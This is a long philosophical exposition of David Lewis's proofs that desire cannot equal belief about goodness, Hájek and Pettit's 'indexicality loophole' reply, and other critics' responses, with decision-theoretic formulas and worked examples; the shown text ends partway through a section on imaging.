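# Hájek and Pettit's "Desire Beyond Belief" and Lewis's argument against desire as belief

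## Lewis's proof that desire is not belief about what is good

Desire-as-Belief is the thesis that a rational agent desires something exactly as strongly as the agent believes it to be good. David Lewis stated it in 1988 to refute it, and gave a shorter refutation in 1996. Both times he starts from the standard theory of rational belief and desire, and concludes that an agent who learns from evidence in the standard way cannot keep desire equal to belief about goodness. In *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004), Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit accept the proofs but argue that the proofs do not apply to views on which what counts as good or right depends on the agent's own state of mind. The dispute belongs to the theory of motivation and to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are. It also bears on the orthogonality thesis about artificial agents, which is that more or less any level of intelligence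 could go with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the best-known statement of that thesis, cites Lewis's 1988 paper in a footnote on Hume.

### The Humean theory and its opponent

The Humean theory of motivation is named after David Hume, who wrote that reason is the slave of the passions. Lewis (1999), in a reprint of his 1996 paper *Desire as belief II*, restates this as the view that belief serves desire. He prefers "desire" because some of Hume's "passions" are calm, and "belief" because reason, strictly speaking, is the faculty that regulates belief. On this view, beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire that is not itself required by belief. Hájek and Pettit connect this with Hume's wider refusal to admit necessary connections between distinct things. Hume found none between events in the world or between states of mind, so for him no belief requires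 a particular desire, even in a perfectly rational person.

Anti-Humeans disagree, and Lewis (1999) gives them an example in *Desire as belief*, a reprint of the 1988 paper. Your university department has to choose between two candidates for a job. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but a little better at philosophy. You would much rather have Neiss as a colleague, but you vote for Meane because you believe that it would be good, all things considered, for Meane to get the job. A belief about what is good seems to have moved you against your desires.

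Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others cold. You have a warm desire when you look forward to having Neiss around and a cold one when you want the department to hire the best available candidate, but cold desires can move people too.

If "desire" covers everything that can move a person, the anti-Humean can't refute the Humean by pointing to an action with no desire behind it, because the Humean can always attribute the action to a cold desire. They have to argue instead about where the cold desire comes from. The anti-Humean can say that it is the belief that hiring Meane would be good, or that nobody could have that belief without the desire. Beliefs and desires both come in degrees, so the natural way to make this exact is to say that the degrees match.

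There is some disagreement about whether the thesis applies to everyone or only to rational agents. Piller (2000), in *Doing What Is Best*, explains that the difference hardly matters for Lewis, who thinks the rational relations among mental states are part of what makes them the states they are. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, read the thesis as a claim about rational agents only, so they doubt that it is anti-Humean. They cite Michael Smith, a prominent defender of the Humean theory, who allows that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to go together. Hájek and Pettit keep Lewis's label "anti-Humean" because they take Hume to have denied even that rationality requires this.

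### Credence, value and learning

Lewis tests the anti-Humean's claim inside decision theory, which describes a rational agent with two functions.

An agent's credence in a proposition A, written C(A), is their degree of belief in A, from 0 (certainty that A is false) to 1 (certainty that A is true). Credences obey the laws of probability. A proposition is a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. C(X given A) is the agent's credence in X on the supposition that A is true, and it equals C(X and A) divided by C(A).

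The other is value. V(A) is the degree to which the agent desires that A be true. Most propositions could come true in several ways, some more welcome than others, and the value of A is an average over those ways. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be mutually exclusive ways for A to be true which together cover every case. Then:

V(A) = V(A₁) × C(A₁ given A) + V(A₂) × C(A₂ given A) + …

Suppose that Meane, if hired, will either write good philosophy (value 0.9) or mostly quarrel with people (value 0.3), and that you think the first is twice as likely as the second. The value of hiring Meane is then 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.7. Each weight in the sum is a credence conditional on A, the proposition that Meane is hired, so worlds in which A is false don't affect the value of A. Lewis's argument against desire as belief depends on this.

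V measures how welcome it would be for A to be true, which may differ from how wise it would be to bring A about. Lewis used causal decision theory to assess the latter. But as Hájek and Pettit explain, he still thought V was the right measure of desirability, which is what the anti-Humean's thesis is about.

Agents also update their credences when they learn, and the usual rule for this is conditionalization. After an agent learns E and nothing else, their new credence in X equals their old credence in X given E. The agent rules out every world where E is false and scales up their credences in the remaining worlds proportionally so that they add to 1.

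### Desire-as-Belief

Lewis pairs each proposition A with a second proposition, which he writes Å and pronounces "A-halo". It is meant to say that A is good. The halo function is the rule that does the pairing. As Hájek and Pettit spell the thesis out, with every "for all" and "there is" in place, Desire-as-Belief says:

For every proposition A there is a proposition Å such that, for every rational agent's credence function C and value function V, V(A) = C(Å).

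Values can be any real number, but credences must lie between 0 and 1, so the equation makes sense only for agents whose values have upper and lower limits, and only when those values are measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis also treats goodness as all or nothing, but his 1988 paper extends the argument to degrees of goodness.

The order of the clauses matters more. Because "There is a proposition Å" comes before "for every rational agent", the same Å must work for all agents at all times. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, instead reads Lewis as allowing each agent a separate halo function. That fits badly with Lewis's wording, since he introduces one function and then refers to any credence distribution whatever. But the proofs would also work on Campbell's reading, because each involves one agent learning one thing and requires only that Å remain the same proposition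 throughout.

### The proof of 1988

Lewis's first proof uses evidence that makes some proposition E more or less likely without settling it. Richard Jeffrey, whose version of decision theory Lewis adopts, had supplied a rule for such cases. If x is the new credence in E, the new credence in Å is

x × C(Å given E) + (1 − x) × C(Å given not-E).

Plotted against x, this is a straight line. The value of A changes in another way. Its weights are conditional credences, so they are ratios, and x appears in the denominator as well as the numerator:

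V(A) = [x × C(A given E) × V(A and E) + (1 − x) × C(A given not-E) × V(A and not-E)] ÷ [x × C(A given E) + (1 − x) × C(A given not-E)].

This is generally a curve, which cannot agree with a straight line for every x. An agent who satisfies Desire-as-Belief before the evidence comes in can therefore violate it afterwards. The two expressions agree for every x only if E makes no difference to how likely A is or no difference to how welcome A would be. As Piller puts it, if Desire-as-Belief were true, no piece of evidence could change both an agent's credence in A and the agent's desire for A.

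Evidence can obviously make someone both more confident that something will happen and more eager for it to happen. Lewis's example borrows characters from *The Pirates of Penzance*. Frederic knows that Stanley has often escaped the pirates' anger by claiming to be an orphan, then learns that he isn't one. Frederic expects the pirates to find out too, so he becomes more confident that they will be angry. He also thinks Stanley deserves their anger, so he wants it more than he did before.

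### The proof of 1996

Lewis later called his first proof "needlessly complicated", and most of the literature uses the second. In that proof, he considers what happens when an agent learns A itself.

If rational agents must satisfy Desire-as-Belief, they must satisfy it both before and after learning A. Before, V(A) = C(Å). Afterwards, the new value of A must equal the new credence in Å, which by conditionalization is the old C(Å given A).

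The next step, which later writers call Invariance, is that learning A leaves the value of A unchanged. The averaging rule seems to guarantee this, because the weights in V(A) are already credences given A, so learning A doesn't change them. If the agent also values each complete world as before, the average stays the same. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, report Lewis's reason for holding those values constant. A world is specific about everything, including what is good in it, so an agent can value it without relying on any further opinion about goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson, among others, reject Invariance and think the proof fails at this step.

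With Invariance in place, the equations join up:

C(Å) = V(A) = new V(A) = new C(Å) = C(Å given A).

The two ends of the chain give C(Å given A) = C(Å), which Lewis calls Independence. Assuming that A is true must not change how confident the agent is that A is good.

This is already hard to believe, because it implies, as Piller says, that nothing can be evidence for its own goodness. Piller retells a case from the philosopher Huw Price, in which Price cares only about money and is the sole heir of an aunt, Agatha. For him, her death would be good if and only if she leaves a fortune, which is less likely in a recession. She would also hate to die when markets are down, and will try to stay alive if they are. Suppose that a recession is as likely as not, that she is twice as likely to die if there is no recession, and that she leaves a fortune if and only if there is no recession. Price's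 credence that her death would be good is then 1/2, but his credence in this given that she dies is 2/3.

An anti-Humean might reply that ideally rational agents never have credences like these. Lewis addresses this reply in the last part of the proof. Suppose an agent satisfies Independence, starting with a credence of 1/4 in each of the four combinations of truth values for A and Å, and then learns that at least one of A and Å is true.

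| Combination | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
| A true, Å true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A true, Å false | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A false, Å true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A false, Å false | 1/4 | 0 |

At the start, C(Å) is 1/2. C(Å given A) is also 1/2, because the conjunction of A and Å has half the credence of A, so A and Å are independent. The agent desires A to degree 1/2, as Desire-as-Belief requires.

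The new information eliminates the bottom row, and the other three rows rise to 1/3. C(Å) is now 2/3, but C(Å given A) is still 1/2, because the two rows in which A is true have grown by the same factor. Å is therefore no longer independent of A. V(A) is also still 1/2, because the agent has not ruled out any way for A to be true, and the relative likelihoods of those ways have not changed. Desire-as-Belief now requires V(A) to be 2/3, but the averaging rule gives 1/2.

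In the department example, let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and Å the proposition that it would be good if Meane did. A reliable colleague tells you only that Meane was not both turned down and a bad choice. You become more confident that hiring Meane would be good. But the news bears on Meane's merits only in worlds where Meane does not get the job, and your desire that Meane get it doesn't depend on those worlds. Hájek and Pettit make the same point without relying on a particular piece of evidence. Moving some credence from worlds where A and Å are both false to worlds where A is false and Å is true raises C(Å) but leaves C(Å given A) unchanged.

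One can fairly wonder whether anyone could learn "A or Å" and nothing more, since it mixes a fact about hiring with a judgement about goodness. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, thinks this is the natural place to resist Lewis's argument. Even if all learning goes by conditionalization, conditionalizing on some propositions may not be a coherent way to learn, and Lewis needs the stronger assumption that conditionalizing on any proposition is. Given that assumption, an agent who insists on Desire-as-Belief cannot revise beliefs by the Bayesian rules, and Lewis thought it clear that we should give up the thesis and keep the rules.

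### Trivial cases and weaker versions

The proof does not apply to every agent. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, its last step requires that the agent's credences in A and in Å lie strictly between 0 and 1, and that the agent's credence that at least one of them is true be below 1. For an agent who satisfies Independence, this is equivalent to Williams's condition that all four rows of the table start above zero. So the thesis can still hold for an agent who is already certain whether A is true or whether A is good. Williams thinks that this does not help the anti-Humean, and he seems right, because a theory of how beliefs about goodness guide desire should apply to people who are unsure what will happen and unsure what would be good.

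The argument also works if desire is only proportional to belief in goodness, so that V(A) = k × C(Å) for some constant k. The same chain of equations then gives k × C(Å) = k × C(Å given A), and cancelling k gives Independence again.

Near-equality fails because the gap can be large. Suppose an agent has independent credences of 1/10 in Å and 1/100 in A. After learning "A or Å", the agent has a credence of about 0.92 that A is good, while C(Å given A) is still 0.1 and the desire for A is unchanged. Desire can also exceed credence. In the four-row example, an agent who learns "A or not-Å" drops to a credence of 1/3 in Å but still desires A to degree 1/2. Hájek and Pettit mention both weakened versions and reject them because desire and credence can differ greatly in either direction.

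### Other versions of the result

Collins's *Belief, Desire, and Revision* (1988), published in the same volume of *Mind* as Lewis's first paper on the subject, considers a qualitative version of Desire-as-Belief, in which the agent either believes something or does not. Bradley and Stefánsson report that Collins showed this version to conflict with plausible rules for revising such beliefs. This largely rules out the suggestion that the contradiction comes from putting numbers on beliefs.

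Another variant keeps belief all or nothing but lets goodness come in degrees. It says that an agent desires A to degree x just in case the agent fully believes that A is good to degree x. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, refutes it briefly. Suppose the agent is evenly divided between two hypotheses, that A is good to degree 0.9 and that A is good to degree 0.1. The averaging rule gives a desire of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. According to the thesis, the agent must then be certain that A is good to degree 0.5, but the agent gives that hypothesis no credence. The thesis can therefore hold only for an agent who has no doubts about how good things are.

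Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995), in *Desire-as-belief implies opinionation or indifference*, returned to Lewis's own version and gave a much simpler proof than his 1988 one. Lewis's 1996 proof, which came later, is shorter still. They showed, as their title says, that desire-as-belief holds only for agents who are opinionated or indifferent. Roughly, an opinionated agent has no uncertainty left, and an indifferent agent finds every live possibility equally welcome. For any other agent, there is some A for which the argument works. Bradley and Stefánsson note that this proof also relies on Invariance, so it gives no independent support to anyone who doubts that step.

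### What Lewis claimed to have shown

Some readers thought the proof threatened much more than a theory of motivation. Graham Oddie, who thought the 1988 argument was unsound, held that if it were sound, it would come about as close to refuting realism about value as an argument could. Lewis encouraged this reading in 1996, when he wrote that if there were propositions nobody could believe without having the matching desire, some of them would presumably be true, and the true ones would be the objective truth about ethics.

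In his 1988 paper, Lewis officially set out only to defend Humeanism "against one sort of opponent", and he allowed that there might be others. The opponent he claimed to defeat holds that the strength of each desire depends on the agent's credence in a proposition about goodness, and that this proposition stays the same however the agent's credences change. Campbell points out that Lewis did not try to refute an anti-Humean who holds that all rational agents value things by the same objective good.

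## Hájek and Pettit's reply: what counts as good depends on the agent

Hájek and Pettit advise anti-Humeans to drop the assumption that Å is the same proposition for everybody. They accept Lewis's proofs, and Hájek and Alex Byrne had already published further results against Desire-as-Belief. Hájek and Pettit's paper appeared in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in March 2004, and again that year in *Lewisian Themes*, a volume on Lewis's philosophy edited by Frank Jackson and Graham Priest.

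Words like "I" and "here" are indexical, so what they refer to depends on who is speaking and where. If "good" is also indexical, and what it refers to depends partly on the agent's state of mind, then the proofs have a gap, which Hájek and Pettit call the indexicality loophole.

### Letting Å change

Desire-as-Belief first assigns a proposition Å to each A and then requires the equation to hold for every rational agent. Hájek and Pettit reverse the order:

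For every rational agent's credence function C and value function V, and for every proposition A, there is a proposition Å such that V(A) = C(Å).

This is Indexical Desire-as-Belief. Because Å now comes last, it may depend on C and V as well as on A. Two people can have different haloed propositions for the same A, and so can one person before and after learning something.

To see where this stops the 1996 proof, write Å₁ for the agent's haloed proposition before learning A, and Å₂ for the one afterwards. The chain of equations becomes:

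C(Å₁) = V(A) = new V(A) = new C(Å₂) = C(Å₂ given A).

If Å₁ and Å₂ are the same proposition, this gives Independence, and the rest of Lewis's argument follows. If they differ, the chain only relates the agent's credences in two different propositions, and nothing absurd follows. The 1988 proof has a similar gap. Its straight line plots credence in a single proposition as the evidence gets stronger or weaker. If Å can be a different proposition for each strength of evidence, credence in Å can follow the same curve as V(A). Collins's result about all-or-nothing belief also assumes that the haloed proposition stays the same while beliefs change.

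The chain of equations still includes Invariance, as V(A) = new V(A). Hájek and Pettit, unlike Bradley and Stefánsson, do not object to it, and give up only the assumption that Å is fixed.

### The four-cell example again

After your colleague's news about Meane, your credence is 1/3 in each of the three remaining combinations of A (that Meane gets the job) and Å. You still desire A to degree 1/2, so Indexical Desire-as-Belief requires there to be some proposition in which your credence is 1/2.

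If those three combinations are the finest distinctions you draw, no proposition has the credence required. Any proposition covers none, one, two or all three of them, so your credence in it must be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Hájek and Pettit mention this kind of problem in a footnote. If an agent's credences take only finitely many values, as they plausibly do for any human being, some degrees of desire may "fall between the cracks". They suggest that one could restrict the thesis to agents whose credences take every value from 0 to 1.

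You can also draw finer distinctions. Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin whose outcome has nothing to do with the appointment and doesn't matter to you. The toss splits each combination into halves, each with a credence of 1/6. Now let the new Å be true whenever A and the old Å are both true, and in half of the cases where A is false and the old Å is true.

| Combination | Coin | Credence | New Å |
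|---|---|---|---|
| A true, old Å true | heads | 1/6 | true |
| A true, old Å true | tails | 1/6 | true |
| A true, old Å false | heads | 1/6 | false |
| A true, old Å false | tails | 1/6 | false |
| A false, old Å true | heads | 1/6 | true |
| A false, old Å true | tails | 1/6 | false |

The new Å is true in three of the six rows, so your credence in it is 1/2, which equals V(A). It is true in two of the four rows where A is true, so your credence in it given A is also 1/2, and both equalities hold again. Hájek and Pettit illustrate this with a diagram in which the boundary of Å moves away as credence shifts towards it.

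But it isn't clear why this new proposition should be called "A is good". It is the proposition that hiring Meane would be good and that either Meane gets the job or the coin lands heads, and nobody means that by "hiring Meane would be good". Meane would be an equally good choice in both of the last two rows, yet the new Å is true in one and false in the other because the coin lands differently.

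A much worse candidate proposition also fits the numbers. It is true only in the two rows where Meane gets the job and is a bad choice, and in the row where Meane is turned down and the coin lands heads. Your credence in it is 1/2, both unconditionally and given A. But if Meane gets the job, it is true only if hiring Meane was a mistake. So the equations alone don't determine which proposition is about goodness.

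### Is the victory too easy?

Lewis foresaw this move and called it "inconstancy". As Hájek and Pettit report, he pointed out in 1996 that if we may choose a halo function to suit each pair of C and V, we only need to find, for each A, some proposition whose credence happens to equal V(A). He thought this "too easy" for any anti-Humean to celebrate, because we would have no reason to say that the proposition we found is the proposition that A is objectively good.

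Hájek and Pettit cite against Lewis his 1988 remark that a trivial truth is still a truth, and add that an easy victory is still a victory. They also complain that Lewis changed the question. The dispute was originally about whether beliefs are necessarily connected to desires, not about objective goodness, but by 1996 Lewis was suggesting that the anti-Humean's real aim was an objective ethics.

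The complaint seems fair, but the retort about easy victories is weak. If any proposition with the right credence will do, the thesis doesn't connect desire with beliefs about value or about anything else in particular. Hájek and Pettit see that more is needed. They distinguish whether we learn something substantive about Å from some version of the thesis from whether such a version would yield an objective ethics. They think both questions remain open, and they don't share Oddie's worry about realism. The views they have in mind are realist in the sense that evaluations can be true or false, and many are true.

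An anti-Humean who wants to use the loophole therefore needs independent grounds for a theory of what Å is. The theory must also be internalist, which means that believing something to be good or right brings a corresponding desire with it, at least in a rational person. Hájek and Pettit survey several candidates without endorsing any.

### Theories of "good"

One candidate is the theory G. E. Moore called subjectivism, on which someone who says that a prospect is good expresses the belief that they approve of it. "It is good that Meane gets the job" then means "I approve of Meane's getting the job". James Dreier's speaker relativism (1990), a more recent and related theory, treats "P is good" as meaning that P accords with the relevant standards, and the context determines which standards those are. Hájek and Pettit assume for their purposes that the relevant standards can be the speaker's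 own.

On both theories, "P is good" can be true when John says it and false when Mary does. Hájek and Pettit explain this with David Kaplan's distinction between character and content. A sentence's character is roughly the rule for working out what it expresses, and its content is what it expresses. "P is good" has the same character for both speakers but a different content for each, just as "I am hungry" does.

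Hájek and Pettit think expressivism leads to much the same conclusion. Expressivists hold that to call something good is to express approval of it, by a convention that speakers follow voluntarily. Jackson and Pettit argued that speakers who follow such a convention will call something good when they believe they approve of it. If so, calling something good comes very close to saying that one approves of it. Many expressivists would resist this step, since they distinguish sharply between expressing an attitude and reporting that one has it.

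### Theories of "right" and "rational"

"Right" applies to options, the things an agent can bring about. Hájek and Pettit observe that people who judge an option right but don't take it owe us an explanation of what went wrong. This is why philosophers often suppose that the judgement goes together with a desire.

Consequentialists hold that the right option is the one that most promotes the good. On the version many consider most plausible, this is the option with the highest expected goodness. The good need not be indexical (it might be the happiness of all sentient beings), but rightness can still depend on the agent, because the consequentialist can calculate the expectation with the agent's own credences.

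Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, describe a case that shows the difference. Someone tosses a coin and puts $100 in Box A if it lands heads, or nothing if it lands tails. Box B contains $80. If the coin landed heads but you don't know how it landed, Box A is the better one to have, but learning that you have Box B is better news.

Suppose you may choose a box and only money matters. Box A has an expected value of $50, so it is right for you to take Box B. If you then glimpse the coin and become 90 per cent confident that it landed heads, the expected value of Box A rises to $90, and it becomes right to take Box A. "Right" here means "right by your current credences", and those have changed. Hájek and Pettit write this as "right" with a subscript for the person's credence function.

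A consequentialist could also make goodness itself relative to what the agent believes is good. Hájek and Pettit find this less plausible, since most people think agents can be mistaken about what is good. They cite Jackson for using the agent's own credences to calculate the expectation, and Peter Menzies and Graham Oddie against it.

Non-consequentialists don't think that we should always produce as much good as we can. If non-violence is good, they may still refuse to start a war that would end all wars, because the war is itself violent. They think the right act must to some degree instantiate the good property in the agent's own conduct. Hájek and Pettit argue that credences matter here too. Someone determined not to harm others has to judge how likely each option is to harm them, and someone determined to keep promises has to rely on memory of what they promised. Even on an extreme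 version, where agents must instantiate the property in their own conduct whatever the consequences, the right act is plausibly the one that maximizes the agent's own expected instantiation of the property, which depends on the agent's credences.

Hájek and Pettit then compare "right" with "rational". In Bayesian decision theory, an option is rational for you if it maximizes expected utility given your own credences and values. Nobody finds it odd that "rational" in this sense depends on the agent, or that a rational agent who believes an option is rational should want to take it. They hope the comparison will make their treatment of "right" look less strange.

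### Disagreement and changes of mind

If "good" means something different for each speaker, it is hard to see how people can disagree about what is good. When I say that hiring Meane would be good and you say that it wouldn't, I report my approval and you report your disapproval, and both reports can be true.

The objection has a precedent in Lewis's work on conditionals. In 1976, he attacked the claim that the probability of "if A, then B" always equals the probability of B given A. He proved that, except in trivial cases, no single proposition can serve as "if A, then B" for every probability function. Bas van Fraassen replied by letting the proposition vary with the speaker's probability function. Hájek and Pettit say that this exchange helped inspire their own proposal. In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (1986), Lewis conceded that his proofs left a view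 of this kind "unscathed". He rejected it for another reason, which Hájek and Pettit quote. If what I assert is not what you deny, or what I later take back, it is hard to see how people can disagree about a conditional or change their minds about it.

Hájek and Pettit answer that speakers may assume they have similar minds, and therefore that something has gone wrong when their attitudes differ. One of them may lack information or have formed the attitude in a bad way. They then have good reason to talk it over, and in that sense they disagree. The answer works best for "right", because if we value the same things but assign different credences, each of us may know something the other doesn't.

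This explains why such conversations are worth having, but it makes disagreement depend on an assumption that people can drop. Two people who have concluded that they are built differently still seem to contradict each other when one calls cruelty good and the other calls it bad. A defender could instead define "good" as "what all of us would approve of if nothing had gone wrong", but Lewis's proofs would then apply, because the proposition would be the same for everyone.

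Lewis's point about changes of mind is harder to set aside, because the loophole depends on Å changing when a single person learns something. So someone who said yesterday that A was good and denies it today need not be retracting the earlier claim.

### Do these theories fit the equation?

Hájek and Pettit assert that on an indexical and internalist view of "good", an agent's credence that A is good corresponds to the agent's desire for A. They don't derive this from any of the theories in their survey, and there are reasons to doubt that it follows.

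Suppose Mary is certain of her own attitudes and desires A to degree 0.3. Her credence that she approves of A is then 1 if even a mild desire counts as approval, and 0 if approval takes a stronger desire than hers, so in neither case does it equal 0.3. Changing the content of the belief to "I approve of A to degree 0.3" doesn't help, since she is certain of that too. If we instead equate her desire with her expected degree of approval, and approving is just desiring, the thesis reduces to the claim that she desires A as much as she desires A.

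The trouble is that a credence that something is good measures confidence, while a desire also reflects how good the thing might be. Russell and Hawthorne make this point against Lewis's original equation. You may be sure that a mystery box is worth having and still hardly want it, because you are sure it holds nothing better than a pair of socks. Or you may think the box is probably good but strongly want to avoid it, because there is a small chance that it contains a deadly python.

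The same mismatch arises with "right". On a scale where $100 counts as 1 and nothing as 0, you value taking Box B at 0.8 and taking Box A at 0.5 before you glimpse the coin. But if you know your own credences and can do the arithmetic, your credence that taking Box B is right is 1, and your credence that taking Box A is right is 0.

It is also doubtful that learning changes the content of "good" on these theories in the way the loophole requires. On Moore's subjectivism, Mary's sentence "A is good" expresses the proposition that Mary approves of A, and John's expresses a different one. But if Mary learns something and comes to approve of A, her sentence still expresses the same proposition, which was false and is now true. Lewis's proofs involve a single agent who learns something, so differences between speakers don't block them.

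One could reply that the sentence means "I approve of A now", so it expresses one proposition on Monday and another on Tuesday. Å does then change, but it would have changed in the same way if Mary had learned nothing. So the reply doesn't explain why her credence in the new proposition should match her new desire.

Dreier's theory does a little better, because the content changes whenever Mary's standards do. But ordinary news usually doesn't change people's standards. When your colleague told you about Meane, you learned nothing about what makes a good appointment. If your standards stay the same, "hiring Meane accords with my standards" expresses the same proposition before and after the news, so Lewis's proof applies to it. The consequentialist account of "right" fits the loophole best in this respect, because it refers to the agent's credences, which change whenever the agent learns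 anything.

A defender might try to avoid the mismatch of degrees by supposing that agents are unsure of their own attitudes. Russell and Hawthorne show that this causes trouble for a closely related principle. They agree that principles of this kind can escape Lewis's style of proof if we tie them to the agent's own state. One such principle is that if you learn that A has value x by your present credences and values, you should then value A at x.

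Now suppose you are looking at a painting that is either a real Rembrandt, worth 15 to you, or an excellent forgery, worth 5. If it is real, you can rule out that it is a forgery. If it is a forgery, you can't rule out either possibility. It is in fact a forgery, so you value it at the average, 10. Someone then tells you that you value it at 10. You can infer that it is a forgery, since you would have valued a real one at 15, and the value you give it drops to 5 instead of staying at 10.

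The case shows that uncertainty about oneself can break a natural link between beliefs about value and desires. It doesn't refute Indexical Desire-as-Belief, though, because that principle doesn't cover what happens when people learn their own values. Russell and Hawthorne add that the indexed principles are less appealing than the originals, because it is unclear why learning how much you used to value something should determine how much you value it now.

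### The spirit of Hume

Hájek and Pettit concede at the end that the way out of Lewis's argument that they offer for "right" and "good" is also available for "rational", even in the subjective sense that a Humean would accept. They take this as a sign that their reply may not offend the spirit of Hume. They suggest that when Hume insisted that beliefs and desires are distinct, he surely meant beliefs about features of the world that don't depend on our desires, not beliefs about matters connected with how those desires are formed. On this reading, Lewis's results support the core of Hume's position. A belief that your own credences and values favour hiring Meane might necessarily bring a desire to hire Meane, but a belief about how good Meane is at philosophy would not.

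## Other replies to the proof, and what they mean for Hájek and Pettit

Hájek and Pettit keep Lewis's equation and let the proposition Å change. Most of Lewis's other critics instead change the equation, the way we measure desire, or Invariance (the assumption that learning A leaves the value of A unchanged). If one of these replies works, an anti-Humean can escape the proof without making goodness depend on the agent's state of mind.

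### Changing the equation

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, thinks that Lewis gave the anti-Humean the wrong thesis. On Broome's view, a rational person desires a thing to a degree equal to its expected goodness. To state this exactly, sort the possible worlds by how good they are, and let Gᵢ be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Desire-as-Expectation then says:

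V(A) = the sum, over every degree i, of i × C(Gᵢ given A).

The earlier calculation that hiring Meane has a value of 0.7 is an instance of Broome's thesis, if we read the values of the possible outcomes as degrees of goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson show more generally that whenever each world's value equals its goodness, Desire-as-Expectation is just the averaging rule rewritten.

Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. Humeans think that people's desires are ultimately what makes a world good, and anti-Humeans deny this. Broome's anti-Humean claims that some desires result from beliefs alone, and that we sometimes need no other desires to explain an action. This doesn't require the degree of the desire to equal any single credence. You can desire Meane's appointment to degree 0.7 without having a credence of 0.7 that it would be good, because, as Broome puts it,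 "an expectation is not a belief".

Williams points out that Broome's thesis only connects desires with beliefs about how good complete outcomes are, when we would also like to know how the belief that it is good to give this money to charity moves someone to give it. Piller thinks everyone should accept some form of Desire-as-Belief for a similar reason. People who deliberate well end up judging one option best, and they want to take it because of that judgment.

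Huw Price, who invented the case of Aunt Agatha, kept belief in goodness but made it conditional (1989):

V(A) = C(Å given A).

Price's reason was that if discovering A would change how much you value it, you should deliberate using the value you would give it after the discovery. His equation gives the right answer for Agatha, because the averaging rule gives her death a value of 2/3, and the credence that it would be good given that she dies is also 2/3. Learning "A or Å" made Lewis's equation fail, but it changes neither side of Price's.

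Piller objects to Price's equation by imagining people who believe that everything that happens is good and that everything good happens. If they are unsure whether A will happen, the equation gives both A and not-A a value of 1. Piller thinks this makes them inconsistent, since they would count both A and its negation as good. But they only have to think that whichever one happens will be the good one, so it seems reasonable for them to welcome either equally.

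Lewis's own answer was that Price's equation is another thesis in disguise. To see why, apply it to a single world w. Given that w is the actual world, the proposition that w is good is either true or false, so w has a value of 1 or 0. Let G be the proposition that is true in exactly the worlds with a value of 1. The averaging rule then gives:

V(A) = C(G given A).

If the halo function is the same for everyone, so is G. Lewis called this thesis Desire by Necessity, because it implies that all rational agents necessarily want the same objective good. It is the special case of Broome's equation with only two degrees of goodness, plus the claim that everyone shares them.

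Lewis said that Desire by Necessity was "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". Campbell explains the remark by separating two Humean claims. The first is that an agent's beliefs don't settle their desires. The second is that two rational agents with the same evidence and the same starting credences can still want different things. Lewis was trying to refute people who deny only the first, while Desire by Necessity denies both. Campbell suspects that Lewis found it too radical to be a serious threat. But this only classifies Price's view, and an anti-Humean who already believes in an objective good that every rational person must want has no reason to be troubled by denying both claims.

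Lewis did not try to refute Desire by Necessity. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, equates it with Broome's thesis and proves that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Desire-as-Expectation is consistent with decision theory by itself, so its defenders can reply by rejecting one of the other conditions.

Campbell uses an equation like Lewis's to argue that the original proof begs the question. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. Trivially, it would be good for such a state to obtain, so Desire-as-Belief gives H a value of 1 and not-H a value of 0. The averaging rule then makes the value of a tautology equal to C(H), and conditionalizing on A turns this into V(A) = C(H given A). If V(A) is also C(Å), then C(Å) is a conditional credence, and Lewis was wrong to draw A and Å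 as two independent propositions that divide the agent's credence into four parts. But according to Desire-as-Belief, Å is an ordinary proposition, so Lewis was entitled to treat it as one. Lewis's 1976 result about conditionals also suggests that no fixed proposition could always have a credence equal to C(H given A). Campbell expects this reply, and answers that it would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave and that the 1976 result is controversial. But an anti-Humean would gain little from escaping one of Lewis's proofs if another refuted the thesis.

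### Changing the measure of desire

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that the anti-Humean could say that Lewis's proof applies only to hyper-idealised agents, or that decision theory cannot express anti-Humeanism. Their other suggestion, which later writers took up, is to measure desire with causal decision theory.

V(A) weights each outcome by how likely it is given A, whereas causal decision theory weights it by how likely it would be if A were true. Williams illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else must have, but if Oswald hadn't shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived.

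Bradley and Stefánsson use Newcomb's problem to show that invariance fails for causal value. You can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Suppose you think the closed box is as likely to be full as empty. Your choice can't affect what is in it, so the causal expected payoff of taking both boxes is $501,000. If you then learn that you will take both, you should be almost certain that the closed box is empty, and the expected payoff drops to little more than $1,000.

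Collins proves that Desire-as-Belief can hold if we calculate desire by imaging. He asks us to picture credence as mud spread over a table, where each point is a possible world. You conditionalize on A by wiping away the mud outside the A region. You image on A by sliding the mud from each point outside the region to the nearest point inside it.

Suppose each world is either good, with value 1, or not good, with value 0, and let Å be true in a world just in case the nearest A-world to it is good. When you image on A, the probability that ends up on good worlds is exactly the probability that started on Å-worlds. The value of A therefore equals C(Å).

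This avoids the failure of Lewis's equation in the case where a colleague tells you that Meane was not both turned down and a bad choice. As before, A is the proposition that Meane gets the job.

| Combination | Credence after the news | Conditionalized on A | Imaged on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, Å true | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| A true, Å false | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A false, Å true | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

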